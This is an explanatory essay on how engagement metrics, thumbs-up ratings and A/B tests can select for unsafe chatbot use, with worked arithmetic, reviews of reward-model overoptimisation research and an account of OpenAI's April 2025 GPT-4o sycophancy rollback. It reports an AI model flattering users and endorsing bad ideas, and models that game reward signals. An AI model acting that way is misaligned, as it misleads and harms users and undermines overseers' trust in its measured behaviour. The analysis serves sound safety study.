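# How product metrics can select for unsafe use of AI

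## How a product metric can make a safe model's use unsafe

A product metric is a number a company uses to judge and steer a product that people already use. The usual metrics for an AI chatbot are the number of people who open it each day (daily active users), the share who return within a set period, such as a week (retention), the time they spend on it, and the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. A company that buys AI tools for its own staff may count how many employees use them each week. Managers look at these numbers when deciding which version of a model to release, which features to turn on by default, and which teams have done well.

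Each of these metrics is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the company actually wants. None measures how much the product helped the user. The metric and the benefit to users usually rise together, since people tend to return to things that help them. But a change to a chatbot can both increase the time people spend on it and make harm more common, even though the underlying model still passes every safety test its developer ran.

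### Why companies steer by proxies

The outcomes a company cares about are usually slow to appear, rare, or hard to measure. A company has to wait six months to find out whether people will still use its chatbot in six months. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 will probably not appear in a sample of 1,000. And the company can't tell whether the chatbot gave good advice about a marriage, because it never sees what happened in the marriage afterward.

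Product teams often call their main goal the North Star metric; long-term revenue and retention are common choices. Jeunen (2024), in *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, describes such metrics as "typically delayed and insensitive", meaning that they move late and may hardly respond to a real improvement. Teams therefore use a faster metric as a proxy. Measurements in *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) show that the more readily a proxy responds in the short run, the less it reflects movements in the long-term goal.

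Companies compare versions of a product using A/B tests. A company randomly assigns users to two groups, gives one the current version and the other a changed one, and compares their metrics after some days or weeks. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the change. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe this practice in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, drawing on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. Platforms with over ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. The standard task is to forecast daily active users six months ahead from seven days of clicks, likes and return visits. Sigerson and colleagues note that the same problem may arise for chatbots, where the change being tested is a tweak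 to the language model or to its system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation).

These short tests mostly do not mislead companies badly. The workshop's participants largely agreed that a positive short-run effect seldom turns negative later, and a Netflix analysis of 200 tests found that the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including content quality. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters, such as those against clickbait. Those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) likewise found strong evidence that ranking items by predicted engagement raises retention,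 and that adding signals of quality can raise it further.

This is good evidence that short-run engagement predicts long-run engagement, but it provides little evidence about safety, because the long-run outcome in these comparisons is also a business metric. Someone who has become unhealthily dependent on a chatbot and still opens it every day after six months counts as a retained user, and would count as a success in a longer experiment too. As Sigerson and colleagues point out, metrics are only one input to a launch decision. A company can therefore weigh harm separately if it has some way to detect it.

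### Goodhart's law

The general worry about steering by proxies is known as Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had until then tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recounts this history in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry reposted by a central-banking blog, and calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

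The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is broader and more absolute than Goodhart's, which includes the word "tend", and neither version specifies the point at which a measure stops being useful. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways the failure happens, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues formally that no one can locate the breaking point in advance.

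Goodhart's entry gives two reasons for the pattern. People who are subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it, and the authority that set the target wants to announce success. Both apply to a product team. One workshop participant gave Sigerson and colleagues an example of what the industry calls metric gaming. Suppose users who are active on day 7 have usually been active on day 60 as well. A team that wants a better day-7 number starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, and the number goes up. Day-7 activity used to predict day-60 activity because it reflected interest in the product, but now it partly reflects the notification.

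Training a machine learning model means adjusting it until it does better on some measure, so, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) observes, deep learning by definition makes a measure the target. But a measure can lose its meaning even when no model is retrained. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated a collection of documents ranked by a fixed language model. Over 20 rounds, a second model rewrote some of the lower-ranked documents to resemble the top-ranked ones, and a third model judged quality. The correlation between quality and resemblance to the top-ranked documents fell in all six subject areas, by an average of 0.068. This simulated effect is modest. The correlation stayed above zero, and average quality did not fall in every area. But the drop was larger than when the rewriting aimed at random features, which suggests that optimizing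 for the ranking caused part of it.

### What tests of single answers leave out

A model is locally safe if it passes safety tests of single answers or short exchanges. In these tests, the developer sends the model a set of prompts, and a person or another model grades each reply. This works well for answers that are dangerous no matter who receives them, such as instructions for making a weapon, but less well for unsafe use. Unsafe use is a pattern, over many exchanges or across an organisation, that harms the user or others, or removes a check that somebody needed.

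The best-documented gap is in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly offer a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have blocked. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* relays OpenAI's later claim that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes to address risk that emerges over time. These are the company's own accounts, and they don't establish the rate of harm in daily use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT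 responses in sensitive conversations* notes that its evaluations are deliberately difficult, so their error rates do not represent average traffic.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that harm can build up through small nudges that are each acceptable but together shift a person's beliefs and habits. They cite families who describe weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, and only rarely a single catastrophic reply. This is a position paper that relies partly on press reports, and it does not establish how common such cases are. But it explains why a grader who reads one reply at a time would miss them.

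Memory adds to the problem because many chatbots draw on facts stored from earlier conversations, whereas test prompts normally come with no history. Replying "That makes sense" is harmless when a user first raises a suspicion, but it may do damage in the fortieth conversation about it.

The safety of an answer also depends on who is asking. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on health and money questions. Another AI model rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, both with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with heavy debts, a chronic illness and little support, the score was 5 ("safe") without the profile and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. For low-risk users, the score stayed the same or rose when the profile was included. Adding personal details to the question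 narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers did not formally check the AI ratings against those of human experts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Their definition of safety also includes how safe advice is "when acted upon", which a transcript doesn't show. An answer about stopping a medicine does no harm to a reader who calls a doctor first. Platforms rarely learn which readers do this, or whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it, as Anderson and colleagues note.

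### Where a metric selects

A metric affects safety through selection, that is, through any process that keeps or strengthens whatever scores well. This can happen in four places.

- In training, through the reward signal, the score that reinforcement learning pushes a model to increase. If thumbs-up ratings feed into that score and users like praise, the model comes to praise more.
- At launch, when a company picks one of several candidate versions. A candidate that ends each reply with a question may win an A/B test on messages per user, though nobody trained it for that purpose. The ChatGPT update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users, involved a launch decision of this kind.
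- In the product's settings: defaults, suggested prompts, memory, usage limits. A team that lifts a daily cap on messages will see time spent go up with the same model in place.
- In the mix of users and uses. A late-night advertising campaign may bring in lonely people who talk for hours, and average session length rises because of who they are.

Training changes the model, and a launch decision replaces one model with another, so a new round of safety tests might detect any resulting danger. But a change in settings or in the mix of users can make the use of a model more dangerous without changing the model itself, even though its earlier test results remain true.

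### An invented example

In a made-up example, a chatbot causes serious harm in 1 of every 100,000 short chats and 1 of every 1,000 long ones. At first, 1% of chats are long. Without changing the model, the company then redesigns the app to reopen the last conversation and suggest something to say next, and the share of long chats rises to 3%.

| Per million chats | Chats before | Expected harms before | Chats after | Expected harms after |
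|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 990,000 | 9.9 | 970,000 | 9.7 |
| Long | 10,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 30 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1,000,000 | 39.7 |

Expected harms double, from about 20 to about 40 per million chats, although the rate within each kind of chat stays the same. If a short chat lasts five minutes and a long one an hour, average time per chat rises about 20%, from 5.55 to 6.65 minutes, so the redesign looks like a clear success on the company's dashboard.

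Safety tests would not detect the increase in harm. A test of 10,000 short chats would produce 0.1 harms on average under either design, so it would most likely find none. Testing long chats as well would show that they are a hundred times riskier, but it would not separate the old design from the new one, since the rate of harm per long chat has not changed. Only counting harms across all real use would reveal the doubling, and the count would have to cover many chats. With 100,000 chats in each arm of an A/B test, the company would expect about two harms in one and four in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same data would clearly show the gain in time spent.

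The example assumes that the additional long chats are as risky as the old ones, which is often doubtful in real cases. Long chats may be dangerous because safeguards weaken as a chat gets longer. Or they may only look dangerous because people in distress tend to talk for a long time, in which case a redesign that keeps contented users chatting would add very little harm. A correlation between long chats and harm is consistent with both explanations.

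### Four questions for each case

The cases below range from chatbots to health insurance, so each account covers the same four points: which metric the company used, what the metric selected for, what the company had tested beforehand, and how good the evidence is that the metric caused the harm.

The question about cause is usually the hardest to answer. The best evidence would be a randomised comparison that measured harm as well as use, but outsiders seldom have one. More often they have a rise in complaints after a launch, which may have come from another change made that week, or an internal document in which managers demand a higher number. Such a document proves what the managers wanted, but it takes separate evidence to show that their demand changed the product and that the change hurt anyone.

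## The arithmetic of choosing by a proxy

Suppose a company has ten candidate versions of a chatbot, compares them in an A/B test, and releases the one that scores highest on its metric. Whether users end up better off depends on why the candidates' scores differ. Let each candidate's metric be

M = B + V

where B is the real benefit to users and V is appeal that comes from validation or habit, such as praise or a nudge to come back tomorrow. V raises the metric but does users some harm, so the true value of a candidate is

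T = B − 0.5V

The company sees only M. The average candidate has a B and a V of zero, so a "gain" below is relative to that average. B and V are independent, so a candidate's benefit doesn't predict its appeal, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The weight of 0.5 is made up for illustration.

### How the winner's gain divides

The standard deviations of B and V, b and v, measure how widely the candidates differ in each. The variance (squared standard deviation) of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the standard deviation of M is √(b² + v²). The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected gain on the metric is 1.54 × √(b² + v²).

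This gain divides between B and V in proportion to their variances. The expected B of a candidate with a given M is M times the covariance of B and M, divided by the variance of M. Since V is unrelated to B, the covariance of B with B + V is just b², and B's share comes to b²/(b² + v²). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the same rule for a score that equals true quality plus independent normal noise. Multiplying each share by the gain in M gives:

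- gain in B = 1.54 × b²/√(b² + v²)
- gain in V = 1.54 × v²/√(b² + v²)
- change in T = 1.54 × (b² − 0.5v²)/√(b² + v²)

Suppose there are two products, one young and one mature. The young product still has obvious faults, so its candidates differ as much in benefit as in appeal. The mature product's team has already made the easy improvements, and the standard deviation of B has fallen to 0.5.

| | Young product | Mature product |
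|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of B | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of V | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of M | √2 = 1.41 | √1.25 = 1.12 |
| Winner's gain in M | 2.18 | 1.72 |
| B's share of the gain | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Gain in B | 1.09 | 0.34 |
| Gain in V | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| Change in true value | +0.54 | −0.34 |

The launches leave users of the young product better off and users of the mature product worse off. The two launches look much alike on a dashboard, since the metric rises by 2.18 in one and 1.72 in the other.

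The change is positive if b² is larger than 0.5v² and negative if it is smaller. When V's standard deviation is 1, the change turns negative once B's falls below about 0.71. Testing more candidates does not move that threshold, but it makes the change larger in either direction. The best of 100 candidates lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which moves the young product's change from +0.54 to +0.89 and the mature product's from −0.34 to −0.56.

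Single launches vary a lot around these averages. About three in ten winners lower true value in the young product, compared with about seven in ten in the mature one, so a company could not tell from one launch which kind of product it has.

### The case for metrics

Most selection on metrics arguably improves products. For the young product, for example, choosing a candidate by the metric gains 0.54, while choosing at random would gain nothing on average. That is about a third of the 1.72 that the company would gain if it could see true value directly, and the company can collect the metric in a week. Fixing a bug or speeding up replies raises M through B, and a team that ignored M would miss many such changes.

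The loss in the mature product also depends on two assumptions. The first is that each unit of V reduces value to users by 0.5 units. If the reduction is c units instead, selection does harm only when c is greater than b²/v², which is 1 for the young product and 0.25 for the mature one. If validation takes away only a tenth as much value as it adds to the metric, the mature product should keep improving. The second assumption is that the candidates' differences in benefit shrink while their differences in appeal do not. If both standard deviations halve, every gain halves and keeps its sign. A team may well run out of ways to please users as quickly as it runs out of ways to help them. The arithmetic doesn't show how often real products resemble the mature one.

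### A safety screen before the test

Suppose the company first runs safety tests on single answers and drops every candidate that fails. If passing is unrelated to B and V, both vary among the remaining candidates as they did before, and the same formulas apply to the smaller group. If five of the mature product's ten candidates pass, the best of the five lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The winner then gains 0.26 in B and 1.04 in V, and true value falls by 0.26. V still makes up four fifths of the gain in the metric.

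The loss is smaller only because the company had fewer candidates to choose from. If it starts with twenty candidates and ten pass, the loss is 0.34 again. Every candidate in the A/B test is now locally safe, but selection among them favours V as strongly as before.

Screening out the least beneficial candidates would raise the average B. It would also leave the remaining candidates more alike in B, so V would account for a larger share of any gain from then selecting by the metric. Reducing V's share requires a screen that responds to V, and therefore some direct measure of V.

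### What the model leaves out

The mature product still has a loss without the assumption of independence. If beneficial candidates also tend to be appealing, with a correlation of 0.5, the loss shrinks from 0.34 to about 0.15, and no correlation short of a perfect one turns it into a gain. Random error in the A/B test doesn't change the sign either, because it reduces the gains in B and V by the same factor.

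Repetition matters more, because the model describes one choice but a product team makes many, each starting from the last winner. With the mature product's numbers, five rounds would raise the metric by 8.6 and lower true value by 1.7 if the spread of the candidates stayed the same. The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A fall of 0.34 in one round could be a small loss for everyone or a severe loss for a few people.

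The model also treats users as fixed, but people change with the products they use. Maier and colleagues discuss this as performativity, a system's influence on the data its developers later use to judge it. Their standard example is a recommender whose suggestions change what people go on to watch. They leave the effect out of their argument because research on it is still preliminary, but they expect it to grow as systems become more influential. In the terms used here, a user who comes to rely on validation may respond more strongly to V in the next A/B test.

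### Four types of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that selection breaks the link between a metric and a goal. Their examples come from wind measurement, school tests and a bounty on cobras, so the product examples below are invented unless a source is named.

Regressional failure is closest to the B + V model. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for whatever separates the measure from the goal. For example, when a team launches the candidate with the highest share of thumbs-up, part of that candidate's lead may come from its cheerful tone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact metric. In their simple version, though, the extra part is harmless noise, so the goal still rises, but by less than the metric does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking basketball players by height alone and calls it the easiest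 type to overcome, since one can correct for it by expecting less. The young product's team, for instance, should credit B with half of the rise in M. The mature product does worse because its extra part lowers the goal.

In extremal failure, selection pushes the product into a range where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. Suppose that people who use a chatbot for 40 minutes a day get more done than people who use it for 10. The company aims for longer use, and a later version keeps some people talking for six hours. The old data included nobody who used it that much. The relation may have been curved all along, but too slightly to notice over the first 40 minutes, or a different process, such as compulsion, may begin beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as separate subtypes, model insufficiency and change in regime. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the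 example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the data, a model trained on it will learn that longer is always better. They report seeing optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have served.

Causal failure occurs when a company raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, the people who open an app every morning may benefit from it most because they have a daily task that it helps with. If the company adds a badge for consecutive days of use, morning visits may go up while the number of people with such a task stays the same. An A/B test would not detect this problem, because randomisation shows that the badge caused the extra visits but not whether a visit still indicates that someone got help.

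Adversarial failure requires a second party with goals of its own. In the cobra bounty story, which may be a legend, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The online equivalent is a website owner who rewrites pages to suit the AI system that ranks them. The CHASE simulation by Gao and colleagues, described earlier, modelled this process. Rank mattered to page owners because when the ranking model wrote an answer with citations, a page it cited had outranked a page it did not cite about 85% of the time.

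The type of failure depends partly on who acts. The previous section described a team that sent a notification every seven days to raise day-7 activity. This would be a causal failure if the company's leadership had chosen the tactic in pursuit of its own goal. If the team chose it to meet a target that leadership had set, it would be the same type of failure as the cobra example.

### Heavy tails

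In the B + V model, testing more candidates never turns a gain into a loss. This result comes from the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Heavy-tailed distributions produce them much more often. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how stricter selection affects the goal when the metric equals the goal plus an error. Most of the paper's results assume that the error is independent of the goal.

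Their results depend on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. An extreme score requires an extreme goal value, an extreme error, or both, and the one with the heavier tail is the more likely cause. When goal and error both follow power laws (a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution) and the goal has the heavier tail, the metric becomes an almost perfect guide to the goal among the top candidates. When the error has a much heavier tail, the correlation between metric and goal among the top candidates becomes negative. If the error is normally distributed, the correlation falls to zero extremely slowly.

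El-Mhamdi and Hoang also work through a case in which the goal has an upper limit and the proxy's error follows a power law. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal rises, peaks, and then falls back to what a random choice would achieve. This case may be relevant to chatbots, because an answer can only help so much with a question, while a feature that gets people hooked might raise time spent enormously. This link is conjecture, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang have no product data.

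For errors of this kind, a suggested rough limit on how selective to be depends on the correlation between metric and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits do not apply to every heavy-tailed error. In an example where the goal also had a power-law tail and the error was small, the harm began only at about the top one in four million, far stricter than choosing one version from ten or a thousand.

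A simulation in the same paper is closer to a real product. A recommender shows a user 100 items in turn, and the user's tastes drift toward what they have already consumed. The metric underestimates this drift, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat as a form of addiction. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest metric scored 986 on the goal, and the best version scored 56,539. They caution that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about practice. It does show that a metric can correlate well with the goal across all candidates even when the candidate with the highest metric does badly on the goal.

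Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. This matters for the B + V model, where the error is M − T = 1.5V and V also lowers the goal. For normal distributions, they show that each unit of metric gained through strict selection brings a gain in the goal equal to

(variance of the goal + covariance of goal and error) / variance of the metric

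This comes to 0.25 for the young product and −0.2 for the mature one. Multiplying by the gains in M, 2.18 and 1.72, gives +0.54 and −0.34 again. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the normal case "benign" because the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the metric disappears. They prove this assuming that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive result. Neither product meets that condition, and the goal falls for the mature one.

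When a metric's error depends on the goal, a lighter tail in the error can make selection worse, which reverses the usual result. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case with a heavy-tailed error in which large errors tend to accompany low goal values. Strict selection then drives the goal toward its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. In an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error's tail is heaviest for the most harmful candidates, and the expected goal can fall without limit even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal. So a company would need to know how its metric's errors relate to harm as well as how large they are.

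### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect come from training language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its score as the reward when training a chatbot. The reward model is a proxy for human judgment, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true quality changes as a developer pushes the proxy score higher.

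Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", scores. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised GPT-3-type language models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores highest, as in the earlier choice among ten candidates, but applied to single answers.

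The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of a statistical distance between the optimised outputs and the original ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning the penalty grew with the logarithm of d in place of d itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, which makes it more than a curve drawn through known points.

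Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak gold score, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than guessing. Independent normal noise could not have caused the fall, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produced answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

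The main limit of the experiment is that the "true" score was itself a model. It measured the gap between the proxy and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that raters may choose an answer that only appears to match their intent. If human ratings already reward V, a "true" score trained on those ratings will reward V too, and selecting for V would appear as an improvement in the experiment.

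Later work has refined this picture, though most of it still uses the substitute. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under best-of-n sampling, given certain conditions, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. True quality can therefore rise and then fall, but it can also improve steadily, as in the young product, or decline from the start, as in the mature one.

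Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They find that the gain grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the distance the developer allows the model to move from its starting point, whichever is smaller. To double the gain through data alone, a developer would have to go from a thousand comparisons to about a trillion. They compare the process to picking the best of several draws from a normal distribution using noisy feedback. The formula closely fitted their experiments, in which a model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold score.

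In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges of creative writing and used them to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story-writing models trained with direct judges turned out better. In one comparison, the model trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the model trained with a direct judge peaked at 961. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The ratings came from another model, which they had trained on Reddit votes, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the experiment gives companies reason to be cautious when they validate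 a metric on past data, because the metric that best matches user benefit in that data may hold up worse than others when used as a target.

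## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Outsiders know an unusual amount about how this happened. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice written just after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer explanation of the training and the launch decision. In November Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

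### The numbers OpenAI watched

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial inside the company, which until then had judged its work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important metric.

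OpenAI also collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers. It used them in training and in A/B tests that compared versions of the model.

### How training came to favour flattery

OpenAI updates a model by testing many small training changes separately and then combining the promising ones. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, which combines several reward signals. According to OpenAI, these signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave.

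The April update combined changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had good reason to add this signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

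Adding a second signal can weaken the influence of the first, even if the first is unchanged. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a user shows ChatGPT a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If only the primary signal counts, training favours the frank reply. If the thumbs signal makes up 40% of the total, the frank reply scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8 and the flattering reply scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2, so training favours the flattering reply.

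The preference flips once the thumbs signal exceeds a third of the total weight. Two changes that each shifted a fifth of the weight toward user approval would therefore look fine when engineers tested them separately but produce a flattering model when combined. This matches OpenAI's description of changes that "had looked beneficial individually", although the company has not disclosed the weights and the real interaction may have been different.

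In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company concluded more firmly, in internal discussions, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI could test this by training the same model again without the added signal and comparing how much the two versions flatter users, but neither account describes such an experiment. Researchers outside the company have since come closer to this comparison in laboratory experiments with simulated feedback, which the next section covers.

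### What OpenAI tested before launch

Engineers produced many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. The intelligence tests included sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and also covered chat performance and personality. OpenAI treats the results of these intelligence tests as a proxy for how useful a model is.

The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, meaning people who deliberately ask for help with something dangerous. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. For models at the frontier of capability, it checked whether they helped with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. It also measured hallucination and deception,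 but mainly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch.

OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of a user's mood or views, but their work was not yet part of the process. The risk was already known. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had described it in 2021, that Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and that OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid.

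A model can refuse every malicious request in such a test and still tell a well-meaning user that a ruinous plan is brilliant. The finalists were locally safe, but they could still differ in how much they flattered users, as in the worked example of a safety screen above. The A/B test then selected among them by what users liked.

### Version HH and the objection to it

A version that staff called HH clearly won the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI is less specific. It says that its A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns, and that the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

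OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good thumbs ratings, and then counted those ratings among the signs that the model was good. A version that had learned to please raters would be expected to score well, so good ratings were weak evidence that training had gone right.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in exaggerated language, and three employees recalled that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

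OpenAI described a milder warning than the employees did. The company wrote that some expert testers had felt the behaviour was slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. If the employees' account is right, the people who approved the launch could have known exactly what was wrong, whereas on OpenAI's account they had only a vague unease to weigh against good metrics.

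There is good evidence that product metrics decided the launch. OpenAI said it had to choose whether to hold back an update with positive evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched because of the positive signals from users. It also said this was the wrong decision. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, and its employees' recollections match it. It is less certain how much the daily return rate counted compared with thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, because only the unnamed employees mention the return rate specifically.

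The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. A few specialists disliked the model's manner, but many more ordinary users liked it. Staff taste can differ from what users need, and teams run A/B tests partly to avoid imposing their own taste on everyone. But users' approval could not show whether flattery was a problem, because people who enjoy flattery will say they like it.

### The release and the rollback

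OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints began at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company had 500 million weekly users at the time, and most people who used ChatGPT during those days probably used HH. OpenAI did not report in either of its accounts that retention or the share of thumbs-up fell before the reversal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an outcry from the most vocal users, who may have been reacting to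 something that the test users had noticed or minded less.

OpenAI withdrew HH, the version its A/B test had favoured, and restored one from late March that staff called GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, and it presumably was more balanced than HH. But Altman had written that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved ChatGPT's mathematics, science and coding.

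If OpenAI first added the new thumbs signal in the April update, the signal can't have caused the flattery in GG, which was released a month earlier. OpenAI had already been using thumbs feedback in some form to shape its models, so user approval may have contributed to GG's flattery too, but neither account establishes that. The evidence is consistent with the new signal having worsened flattery that was already there.

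### Why the A/B test could not see rare harm

Suppose OpenAI had wanted its A/B test to detect harm as well as popularity. In a hypothetical test, 100,000 users get the old version and 100,000 get the new one. The new version raises next-day retention from 50% to 51%. It also raises the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania by one fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. The 0.07% starting rate is the share OpenAI later reported for a week of ChatGPT use.

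| In each group of 100,000 | Old version | New version | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | 50,000 | 51,000 | 1,000 | 224 | 4.5 |
| Users with signs of psychosis or mania | 70 | 84 | 14 | 12.4 | 1.1 |

The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce between the two groups. For a rare condition, it is roughly the square root of the total number of cases, here √(70 + 84) = 12.4. Analysts commonly treat a difference as real when it exceeds about two standard errors. The gain in retention would exceed that threshold in about 99 of 100 such tests. The rise in psychosis or mania would exceed it in only about one of five, so the test would usually show a clear benefit and no detectable harm.

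Among 500 million weekly users, the same rise would affect 70,000 more people each week. OpenAI would have needed about 600,000 users in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. It could have arranged that, since the two groups' combined 1.2 million people were about a quarter of 1% of its weekly users. It would also have had to run the test for long enough, because a delusion that takes weeks to develop will not appear in a test of a few days.

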